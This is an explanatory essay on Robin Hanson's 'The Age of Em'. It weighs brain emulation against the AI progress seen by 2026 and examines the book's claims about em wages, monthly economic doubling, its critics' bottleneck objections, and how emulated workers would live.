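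Bostrom looks right about the order, but not for the reason he stressed, since language models owe little to brain scans. Hanson's reasoning was better than his conclusion, because language models did inherit a vast amount of human detail at once, though they got it from what people had written. Neither man seems to have given much weight to this route, which doesn't require scanning brains or modelling their cells. Being partly right won't help Hanson in his bet with Fox, because the terms place general algorithms from AI journals at Fox's end of the scale.

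### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In software, AI can often complete enormous jobs if the results are easy to check (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*).

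The speed of the change surprised specialists. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

AI progress is uneven, and people still do household chores such as unloading the dishwasher. But "less than halfway to human level" is no longer a believable description of AI in mathematics, programming or forecasting. Ems haven't arrived yet, so Hanson's assumption could now come true only if AI got worse.

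Hanson prefers to measure AI progress by how much AI earns. He has argued that AI will be close to displacing people when it earns a large share of world income, and human workers still earn far more than AI does. This measure is a useful check on excitement about demos, but it understates how much work cheap machines do. An AI that does a job for a hundredth of the usual wage adds only that hundredth to AI's total income.

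### How far emulation has got

Emulation research has also advanced a great deal since the 2008 roadmap, but it started from a much earlier stage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

Wiring maps have improved most. Researchers make them much as Bostrom described, from slices tens of nanometres thick. Software traces each neuron, and people correct its mistakes. Dorkenwald, Schlegel and their colleagues published the complete map of a female fruit fly's brain in 2024, and a team led by Berg added a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025. Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. The MICrONS project's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025), about 0.2% of the brain, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The largest human sample is also about a cubic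 millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Simulation has also been most successful in flies. Models of the whole fly brain, built on the wiring maps, correctly predict how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Some simulations are close to the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons, don't copy any particular person's brain, and mainly test whether computers can run models that large.

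The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. Reducing the cost to $1 billion would require a further 8,600-fold drop, which would take about 70 more years at the average pace of the past forty. That agrees with Hanson's "within a century", but it is the same kind of extrapolation as his and could fail in the same way. AI tracing has recently cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more.

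Storage is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, but the best compression methods might shrink that to around 20 million terabytes.

Computers are the most advanced of the three technologies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, about as much as four to seven of the largest AI chips hold. At the same amount of memory per neuron, a human brain would need something like 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Big data centres have that many, so a laboratory could probably run an em if it had one. Running it would be very expensive, though, and Hanson's scenario requires ems that cost less than human workers. More detailed cell models would raise the cost further.

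As the A, B and C example suggests, the hardest part is working out how strongly one neuron affects another. Electron microscopes show where neurons touch but reveal little about the molecules that determine the strength of the effect. Researchers can measure the effects in a living brain, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and 1% in mice. The worm has only 302 neurons and researchers have about ten complete maps of its wiring, yet models of it still reproduce only certain behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using small animals to learn how structure determines function, then applying the rules to mammals, whose brains may never be fully recordable. Nobody knows yet whether those rules will carry over, or which of the brain's many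 chemical signals an emulation can safely leave out.

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for brain emulation as 2064. Even if he is right, AI has nearly four more decades to improve before then.

### Could the em scenario still matter?

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was news, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. He thought emulations "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He had made a bet along similar lines with Matthew Barnett. When Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about it in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, they gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning as of autumn 2024.

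More recently, Hanson has turned to falling birth rates. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he says he now expects innovation to stop for several centuries, starting in about 40 years, because a shrinking population will produce fewer new ideas. He calls human-level AI before then an "off chance". *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* allows that cheap human-level AI could prevent the pause if it came soon enough. Given what AI can do in 2026, "off chance" is much too low. Hanson hasn't dropped the em scenario, and he gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in 2026.

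Hanson's best case for the relevance of *The Age of Em* doesn't need ems to arrive before human-level AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he observes that old technologies often survive alongside new ones when the technologies and their uses are varied, just as people still walk although they have cars. Human minds are losing work to software partly because they run on biological hardware that doesn't improve, whereas ems would run on the same chips as the software. He therefore expects ems to win back many jobs that people had lost to computers. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income, he thinks the book would describe their world fairly well. In the book, he had given at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and this argument raised his estimate to 80%.

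The argument has a serious weakness in Hanson's own assumptions. If nobody can redesign ems, they can get faster and cheaper but not much cleverer, while AI keeps improving in every way. Running on the same chips as AI doesn't help ems much if an em needs thousands of chips to do what an AI does with a few. Hanson also pictured software that people assemble from separate modules, which he expected to stay worse than brains at the things brains do best. A language model is a single trained network that handles a huge range of tasks, so there may be fewer parts of the economy where ems can still compete.

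People might still make ems for other reasons. Some would want to outlive their bodies, and some researchers hope that machines built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. AI may even make emulation possible sooner by doing the neuroscience. But those ems would arrive in an economy that already had many capable machine workers, so most ems might never find work.

The parts that depend on human psychology, such as how ems would feel about their copies, would then describe a small minority. The book's economics could apply more widely, because much of it assumes only that workers can be copied in large numbers, as AI systems already can be.

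## Why would wages fall and growth speed up if minds could be copied?

A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a trained em could be added in the time it takes to copy a file and find a computer to run it. Hanson thinks this would push wages down close to the cost of running an em and let the economy double about once a month.

### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson set out the argument about wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he calls ems "uploads". He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered the chance to be copied. The copy would have to start without the lawyer's job, spouse or possessions. The lawyer has no particular wish for more people like herself, so she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living. It would be if contract lawyers earn good money, even if the copy had to borrow the price of her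 computer and repay it from her wages.

The same goes for each further copy. Each new lawyer lowers the pay a little, and the original keeps agreeing until pay reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Hanson argues that even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves on these terms, it makes little difference as long as some agree and those who do are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. The world then has more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their work, and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession.

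Hanson accepts that few people with valuable skills would agree to live on a subsistence wage today, but he expects those few to multiply. Investors would seek them out, because a capable worker who needs little is the most likely to repay a loan. After enough rounds of copying, most uploads would be copies of the few people most willing to work for low pay. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, since an upload who spends too little on itself works badly.

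### Why machines have raised wages so far

Average wages have risen enormously over the past two centuries, even though people have long feared that machines would take their jobs. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* explains how mechanization could raise wages for a long time and then cut them.

Different jobs usually complement each other, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. Within a single job, though, a machine can replace a person. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that mass-producing cars by machine raised the pay of car designers and lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. He compares the jobs in the economy to a landscape with the sea rising over it. The sea has covered the jobs that machines do best, and people on the remaining land have become richer. But if much of that land is a plateau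 at about the same height, a small further rise could flood most of it at once. Hanson expects the arrival of ems to cause such a flood, because they would be good at nearly everything people are good at.

In Hanson's model, wages are a fixed share of output per person as long as no machine can replace a whole worker, so they rise with the economy. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a worker earns no more than a computer doing the same job would. From then on, wages follow the price of computers. He assumes that this price halves every two years, which would cut wages about a thousandfold in twenty years.

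The change could be quick. In one of his illustrations, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years. People could still earn good money from services that customers want a human to provide, if the rich keep spending a steady share of their income on those services.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a similar result from a newer model, in which AI raises wages while it complements labour and lowers them once it is a close enough substitute. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after machines could do whole jobs.

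### What would an em earn?

Hanson gave a rule for em wages in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. In a competitive market, the wage for a type of job falls to:

Wage = hardware and running costs + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium

The premium is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

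Suppose it costs $1 million to train an em as a tax lawyer, and each copy works for 10,000 hours. If there is only one copy, its wage has to include $100 an hour for training. With ten copies that falls to $10, and with a thousand it falls to 10 cents. If hardware and power cost $2 an hour, each of the thousand can work for little more than $2.10 an hour. Training would add much to wages only in jobs that need very few workers.

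Hanson argues that talented workers would also stop earning much more than others, in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on the blog Econlib by Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of his at George Mason University. Employers today pay more for unusually clever or healthy workers because such workers are scarce, but copying would make the best worker as plentiful as any other. Hanson concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost much more.

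Hanson thinks it would take few originals to bring this about. In his summary of the book's chapter on labour, he says that almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of hardware and utility costs by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 humans whose ems compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds.

A thousand people could be enough to run an economy, because one original can be copied to fill every vacancy in a trade. More originals are useful mainly because they make it more likely that someone excels at each kind of work, and because they provide competition. If only one clan could do a job well, it could limit its copies and charge what it liked, unless a second clan was nearly as good and would work for less. The argument doesn't require exactly 1,000 originals, but it does require the clans to compete, since they could keep wages high by agreeing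 to restrict copying.

Wages would stay above hardware cost partly because ems need rest. An em who works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen uses three hours of computer time per hour of work, so its hourly wage has to be at least three times the hourly cost of hardware. Training and the premium would add a little more. Hanson expects employers to avoid much of this cost by using spurs, which work for one shift and then end or retire.

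Laws could stop the fall in wages, but Hanson thinks they would have to apply everywhere. A country that set a high minimum wage for ems would lose business to countries that didn't, and its employers would be tempted to run hidden copies. Global limits on copying could work, but he thinks they would require strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. He may be too pessimistic, because the most advanced computer chips come from a small number of large factories, so governments might be able to track hardware more easily than software.

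### Ten times the machines, ten times the workers

Economists often describe production with a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.3 is capital's share of income, and labour gets the other 0.7. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which here equals 0.7 × Y ÷ L. The table shows what happens when capital or labour grows tenfold and technology stays the same.

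| Change | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the capital | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Ten times the labour | 5.0 times | 0.5 times |
| Ten times both | 10 times | no change |

Today's economy is close to the first row. Factories can make machines quickly but can't make people, so extra machines soon have too few workers to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution but earns only about a quarter of all income. Most of the growth in incomes must therefore have come from something else, mainly better technology.

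Ems would move the economy to the last row. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that once factories can make workers as well as machines, growth no longer requires innovation. Doubling the factories doubles everything they make, including the next factories. Economists call this an AK model because output is a constant times capital (Y = A × K) when capital includes the workers. The economy grows at a steady exponential rate, which depends on how long a set of factories takes to produce another set.

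The last row of the table also shows that fast growth doesn't by itself lower wages. For wages to fall, labour has to grow faster than the things it works with. Hanson expects this at first because every em who earns more than it costs gives someone a reason to make another. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that computing hardware doubles every few years, whereas doubling the railways of the United States would be very hard. Land can't be doubled at all. Better technology could outweigh these shortages for many years, but Barnett thinks innovation must eventually slow, leaving land and energy too scarce to keep wages up. He gives a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

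Barnett also answers the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage at something. This is true, but it shows only that people and machines gain by trading with each other, not that a person's share of the gain will buy enough food.

### From faster growth to monthly growth

Hanson's early model supports much faster growth, but not monthly doubling. With settings he considered conservative, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers and by 45% a year afterwards, so the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If jobs reserved for humans still account for 5% of output, the doubling time falls only to 27 months.

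These results are sensitive to the model's settings. When Hanson raises the shares of income going to labour, computers and other capital by a fifth, the doubling time drops from 18 months to less than six. When he lets technology improve with experience, a slight fall in human labour's share makes growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. The model also assumes that new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them.

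In his 2008 article, Hanson thought that being able to make workers on demand could easily double or quadruple growth. He expected the rest of the increase to come from falling computer prices and faster innovation.

*The Age of Em* bases its estimate of a month partly on how fast factories can duplicate themselves. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other parts took equally long, or in five weeks if they took ten times as long.

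This is weak evidence for how fast a whole economy could double. Such a printer can't make parts like motors and electronics, which come from long supply chains that use some of the most complicated factories in the world. Doubling the economy would also mean doubling the mines, power stations and chip plants, which can take years to build. Ems could speed up the design and management of such projects, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

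### How much can three eras tell us?

Hanson's other evidence is the acceleration from foraging to farming to industry. The economy's doubling time fell from roughly 250,000 years to 1,000 and then to 15, shrinking by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of 67. If the next factor is between those two, the new doubling time will be about 22 to 82 days.

The two-week estimate that Bostrom mentions starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15. The 6.3-year figure comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. It is the doubling time that the industrial economy eventually reaches on his preferred curve. The world economy has not made a lasting move towards that rate since 1998. At its recent growth rate of around 3% a year, it takes more than twenty years to double.

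Hanson also fitted a second curve, which treats the rise of industry as two jumps in growth that cut the economy's doubling time first to 58 years and later to 15. This curve has the same number of adjustable settings as the preferred one and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. But it gives four possible values for the next doubling time, ranging from 18 days to four years. So the forecast depends heavily on whether one counts the Industrial Revolution as one change or two.

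Hanson tested both curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. It actually grew 37-fold. The curve with the extra jump predicted 35-fold growth, and the one he prefers predicted 22-fold. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates, because his preferred curve had put the start of the industrial era too late.

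Three eras provide only two ratios, which are too few to give a good estimate of how much a third might differ. If each ratio is a random draw from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time will be between about two weeks and four and a half months. The 90% range runs from 44 minutes to 160 years. Both ranges hold only if there is another era and it resembles the last two.

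The data for the earliest era are also very poor. Hanson's series has 54 points, but before 10,000 BC it relies on two population estimates. Holden Karnofsky observes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the same history could reflect one continuous acceleration rather than separate eras, in which case there is no regular sequence of jumps to extend.

Hanson has usually been open about how weak this evidence is. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he gave a range from one month to four years. *The Age of Em* calls the trend only a weak clue, though one of the few concrete ones available, and picks one month as a definite number for the rest of the book. The history counts against the claim that growth can never speed up a hundredfold, because growth has apparently done so before.

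### Caplan: hundreds of bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He says hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including natural resources, suitable locations and zoning rules. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Bottlenecks may delay the start of a new era, as they probably did before, but his book is about what happens after people overcome them. He also thinks a city or nation would have a very strong reason to remove obstacles if that might let it dominate the world.

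In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan answered that for the economy to double every month, it would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not a fixed set. He thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if ems arrive. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth with data would agree with him. A few days earlier, in another Econlib post, he had gone further and said that the world economy will never double even in a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what bottleneck could be so stubborn that no advance in technology would let people double it in a year.

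Caplan is right that Hanson's evidence is too weak for such an extraordinary forecast. He also makes a good point about accelerating bottlenecks. Even a city that could approve a power station in a week, far faster than today, would be too slow if the number of approvals it needed doubled every month.

But he is far too confident in the other direction. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades with ordinary human workers, so it shouldn't be surprising if an unlimited supply of skilled workers raised world growth from 3% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere. Still, a list of obstacles doesn't show which of them would hold growth to 6% rather than 60%.

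Another of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, asked what the ems would produce if their output doubled every month, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. So the economy would grow mostly by adding more ems, with little improvement in how each one lives.

### Factories and energy

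Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* tries to estimate the physical limits more carefully. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace them. With today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. Doubling in days or weeks comes only in the third stage, with nanotechnology (tiny machines that can build almost anything).

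If *The industrial explosion* is right, Hanson's timing is about twelve times too fast for an economy with familiar factories, and Caplan's claim that the economy will never double in a year is doubtful too. Yudkowsky's reply to Caplan also relied on nanotechnology, and neither Hanson's 3D printers nor his three eras show that nanotechnology is possible.

Energy is a separate limit on growth. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. An economy that put all its power into making more panels would need about eight months to double its energy supply, however fast its ems could think. To double it every month, the economy would need panels that generated the energy used to make them in about six weeks. Better panels or other power sources might make this possible, but copying workers would not be enough by itself.

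Rapid doubling would also soon reach the Earth's physical limits. If energy use doubled every month from today's level, after about 13 months it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. More efficient computers could postpone this, since output can grow faster than energy use. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, so the limit is a problem for his forecast mainly if the era starts from an economy as large as today's.

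### Which assumptions produce an explosion?

Recent economic models disagree about growth mainly because they treat bottlenecks differently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that AK models depend on a parameter having an exact value. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K includes everything that factories can make. Growth is exponential only if α is exactly 1. If α is lower, growth slows down, and if it is higher, output reaches infinity in a finite time. A small difference in α therefore decides the result, as a small difference in recalcitrance does in Bostrom's takeoff equation.

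The objection is correct about the very long run, but it matters less for an era that lasts only a couple of years. If people invest a fixed share of output and nothing wears out, capital's growth rate is proportional to K^(α − 1). The table shows that rate, relative to its starting value, as capital grows.

| α | After capital grows 1,000-fold | After capital grows a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
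| 0.3 (human labour stays fixed) | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 200% | 398% |

If α is 0.9, perhaps because land and other fixed resources account for a tenth of production, capital can still grow a million-fold before its growth rate falls to a quarter of its initial value. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't depend on α being exactly 1, but it does require that factories can make nearly every important input.

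Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, doubt that this will be true any time soon. In their model, every task is essential and more of one can't easily make up for less of another. They call the slowest tasks "weak links". In a simple version with equally important tasks, suppose machines make some tasks unlimited and free while the rest stay as they were. Output doubles if machines do this for half of the tasks, rises tenfold at 90%, and rises a hundredfold at 99%. Workers who moved into the remaining tasks would increase these gains, but output would stay finite until machines could do every task.

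Jones and Tonetti fit the full model to American data since 1950. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. The estimates are preliminary. They rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

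*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Such bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth while it can do only some jobs. They are a weaker objection to Hanson, because his assumption removes them all at once. An em with a suitable robot body could do any job that its original could do. Only bottlenecks unrelated to labour, such as energy, land and building time, would remain.

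Feedback also speeds up growth in other models. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a growing economy produces more data, the data make machines more productive, and machines take over more tasks. Capital and labour may complement each other at first, but capital gradually makes labour almost unnecessary, and output becomes infinite in finite time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more money, the earnings buy more computing power, and the computing power makes the AI better. This loop can operate inside a single company long before it visibly affects the whole economy. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how strong each link is.

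Forecasters also disagree about when machines will be able to do most tasks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, mostly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. At 13% the economy would double in a little under six years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. Both would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far slower than the monthly doubling Hanson describes. A model in which output becomes infinite must pass through monthly doubling, but only because it leaves out the time and energy needed to build things.

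## How would emulated people live, and can social science predict it?

Hanson spends more of *The Age of Em* on how ems would live than on wages and growth, including how fast they would think, where they would keep their hardware, whom they would trust and what they would believe in. He thinks he can say so much because ems would be poor. In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he argues that predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing a lot about what they want, whereas poor ones mostly do whatever it takes to survive.

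### Speed and distance

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A faster em costs more per second but finishes sooner, so a given amount of thinking costs about the same at any speed, and employers can choose a speed to suit the job. An em that drives a slow truck can think slowly, one that deals with humans runs at human speed, and managers run fast so that they can coordinate more work.

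Hanson's best guess is that the typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. He bases this on a trade-off between how fast ems run and how many colleagues they have within reach. People react in about a tenth of a second, so they don't notice shorter delays in a conversation. For a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to get there and back, so Hanson says kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

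Running slowly has a different drawback. If the economy doubles every month, an em at human speed would find its training out of date almost at once. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, would experience a month as about 83 years, close to the century or so that Hanson expects a career to last. Its world would seem to change more slowly than ours does to us.

This part of the argument depends heavily on the growth forecast. If the economy doubled once a year instead, an em would need to run at only 83 times human speed to experience the same 83 years per doubling, and it could chat easily with colleagues 180 kilometres away.

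Ems get along best with others who run at about their own speed, so Hanson expects speeds to clump, with each group running about eight times as fast as the one below. It takes about seven such steps to get from human speed to a million times that. He expects these groups to become social classes, because the faster ems embody more wealth, win arguments and occupy the best locations. Most of the slowest would be retirees. An em who retires at 1% of its working speed pays 1% as much for hardware, but Hanson compares these slow retirees to the ghosts in stories, who know little about the present and can do little to affect it.

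Signal delays also give ems a reason to crowd together. Traffic is one of the main limits on the size of human cities, but two ems in the same city can meet without moving their hardware. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few huge, dense cities. Cooling pipes would fill about half of each city, perhaps carrying slushy ice in and nearly boiling water out. An hour's drive would feel like almost six weeks to a kilo-em, so cities would make most things locally.

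Caplan doubts Hanson's claims about cities. In *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), he points out that telecommuting hasn't had much effect on city size so far, and he asks why virtual beings would need to live near anyone. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) gives Hanson's answer that virtual reality would be a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only at close range. Hanson's argument is stronger, provided that ems really do run very fast. It depends only on the speed of light and human reaction times, not on what ems are like as people.

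### One em's working day

A clan is all the ems copied from the same original human. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Members would trust one another more than relatives do today, so clans would borrow money, bargain over pay and accept legal liability as groups. An em could learn about its own future by watching older copies in the same job, and could find out how its marriage was likely to go. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), an earlier chapter on the same subject, Hanson expected ems to base their identity less on their personality and more on their team, which makes sense if millions of others have the same personality.

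An emulated accountant, Ana, might use spurs, which are copies that end or retire after a short task. She runs at a thousand times human speed, so her whole day, including sleep, takes 86 seconds on a human clock. When she starts work, well rested, she makes five spurs. Each remembers everything Ana remembers, including the decision to make spurs, and spends an hour checking one client's accounts. They finish 3.6 human seconds later and leave her short reports. Ana works for 12 hours, or 43 human seconds, on the reports and on harder problems that will teach her something. By the time she stops for the evening, the spurs have ended or gone into slow retirement, and she doesn't remember doing their work.

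Because spurs never need to rest, an hour of their work costs half as much as an hour of Ana's, and a third as much as an hour from an em who works eight hours a day. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. When a spur ends, its experience is lost, but Hanson still expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, with many of their tasks taking about an hour.

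In a talk on the book, Hanson gives a more extreme example. A plumber makes a thousand copies every day, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one goes on to the next day. After twenty years, the plumber remembers working two hours a day, though the copies together spent about 99% of their hours working. When someone in the audience doubted that ems would fail to notice this, Hanson said they would know the truth if asked, but would be fooling themselves a little, much as people do now to feel all right about going to work.

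Spurs also let people check a secret without learning it. Suppose a president wants to start a war and can't reveal the reasons. A copy of the president and a copy of a doubtful citizen go into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains everything. The only output is a yes or no from the citizen's copy.

Hanson compares a spur facing its end to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase the evening from memory. That person could think "I'm about to die" or "I just won't remember this tomorrow". He predicts that ems will take the second view because it helps them get along in their world, whether or not it is philosophically correct. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing the book on his blog Computational Complexity, suspects that ems who are just like humans may not want such short lives, and that the book is about the ideal economic beings Hanson would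 like people to be. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying less on rationality than on culture, which can pressure people into being content with what it requires of them.

Hanson could also point to selection. If a thousand people out of eight billion sincerely don't mind being a spur, employers can copy those people and ignore everyone else. This is a strong argument, but Caplan uses the same kind of argument against Hanson to predict that very different people would populate the em world.

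### Farmers' values

Hanson predicts what ems would value partly from the kind of people employers would copy. If employers copied only the most productive people, the typical em would be as exceptional as a Nobel Prize winner or an Olympic champion. Research on productive people suggests that ems would be conscientious, often married and often religious. Most would be near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson puts at a subjective 50 or more. He expects them to work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most to be workaholics who like their jobs.

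Hanson also predicts ems' values from their income. In his account, farming required people to accept inequality, war, property and marriage, all fairly alien to foragers, and it took religion and strong pressure to conform to make them do so. Industry has made people rich enough to ignore some of that pressure, so they have drifted back towards foragers' attitudes to matters such as leisure and democracy. Ems would be poor again, so Hanson expects them to care more than we do about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, though not to return to farmers' attitudes to sex.

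On Econlib, Caplan objects that income has almost no correlation with conservatism. He says rich people and rich societies are more socially liberal but more economically conservative. Hanson replies that he had explained which kind of conservatism he meant and had cited studies comparing the culture and wealth of nations, so the disagreement is partly about what "conservatism" means.

A bigger problem is that ems wouldn't be poor in the way farmers were. They needn't suffer hunger, sickness or grime, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They would also remember growing up in a rich society. If farmers were religious and obedient because one bad harvest could kill them, ems might not become so. Selection is a better argument for Hanson's prediction, because clans whose values helped them work would get more copies, regardless of what had made farmers religious.

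In a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, the sociologist Steve Fuller asks whether ems would stay so human. He observes that Hanson effectively erases the distinction between labour and technology. He also notes that language let humans set themselves apart from other primates, and suggests that ems might likewise come to find human needs hard to relate to. Hanson accepts that this could happen after enough change. In the short run, though, he thinks humans are more likely to reject ems than the reverse, because people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. He says that only half of those who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter think the person who comes out will be them, while nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they were the person who went in.

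Fuller also suggests that a range of part-human, part-machine creatures might blur the line between humans and ems. Hanson thinks biological hardware has too many disadvantages for such mixtures to compete.

Fuller's other practical doubt is that computers still need far too much energy to do everything a brain does. Hanson answers that ems would use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. But this relies on reversible hardware, which would recover most of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, would need 20 kilowatts if it were only as efficient as a brain.

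### Looking under the lamppost

Hanson takes what most specialists in each field agree on and applies it to the one technology he assumes, brain emulation, moving on when a question becomes hard. He readily compares this to looking for your keys under the lamppost. He also skips the transition to the em era, because people are harder to predict during an upheaval than after they have adjusted to it.

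Hanson relies mainly on supply and demand, which is why he assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He describes what would happen if people did the least to prevent it. A government that successfully limited copying would make most of his predictions false without showing that his economics was wrong.

Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, welcomes Hanson's use of social science, because most people who write about uploading come from physical science, computing or philosophy. But he finds some of Hanson's extrapolations strained. For example, Hanson cites a news article about Amazon's large data centres to support the claim that ems would benefit from clustering in cities. Baum accepts that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but the size of the data centres doesn't show that they would be. He is right, although signal delay is a better reason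 to expect dense cities, and that argument doesn't depend on the article.

Baum also thinks the book reflects Hanson's personal tastes. Hanson spends several pages on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and on combinatorial auctions, which let people bid on bundles of items. He has promoted prediction markets for years, and Baum thinks these pages reveal little about ems. Hanson includes them because he expects fierce competition to force ems to adopt more efficient institutions. But firms also compete today, and few run on prediction markets. Either the markets are less useful than he believes, or competition rewards good ideas more slowly than his method assumes.

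### Thirty likely claims

Scott Alexander found the amount of detail in *The Age of Em* weird, and mentions its two pages on how people in the far future might swear. Each new detail also makes the whole picture less likely to be true. If a book makes 30 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8^30, or about one in 800.

Hanson accepts this and puts the chance that his exact scenario will happen at much less than one in a thousand. (Fortnow mistook this for the chance of an em world developing at all, which is much larger.) Hanson replies that a scenario can be useful if it resembles what happens. In the example, about 24 of the 30 claims would be right on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least 20 would be. In 2016 he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held,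 and in at least 10% overall, though elsewhere he has put the overall figure at 5%.

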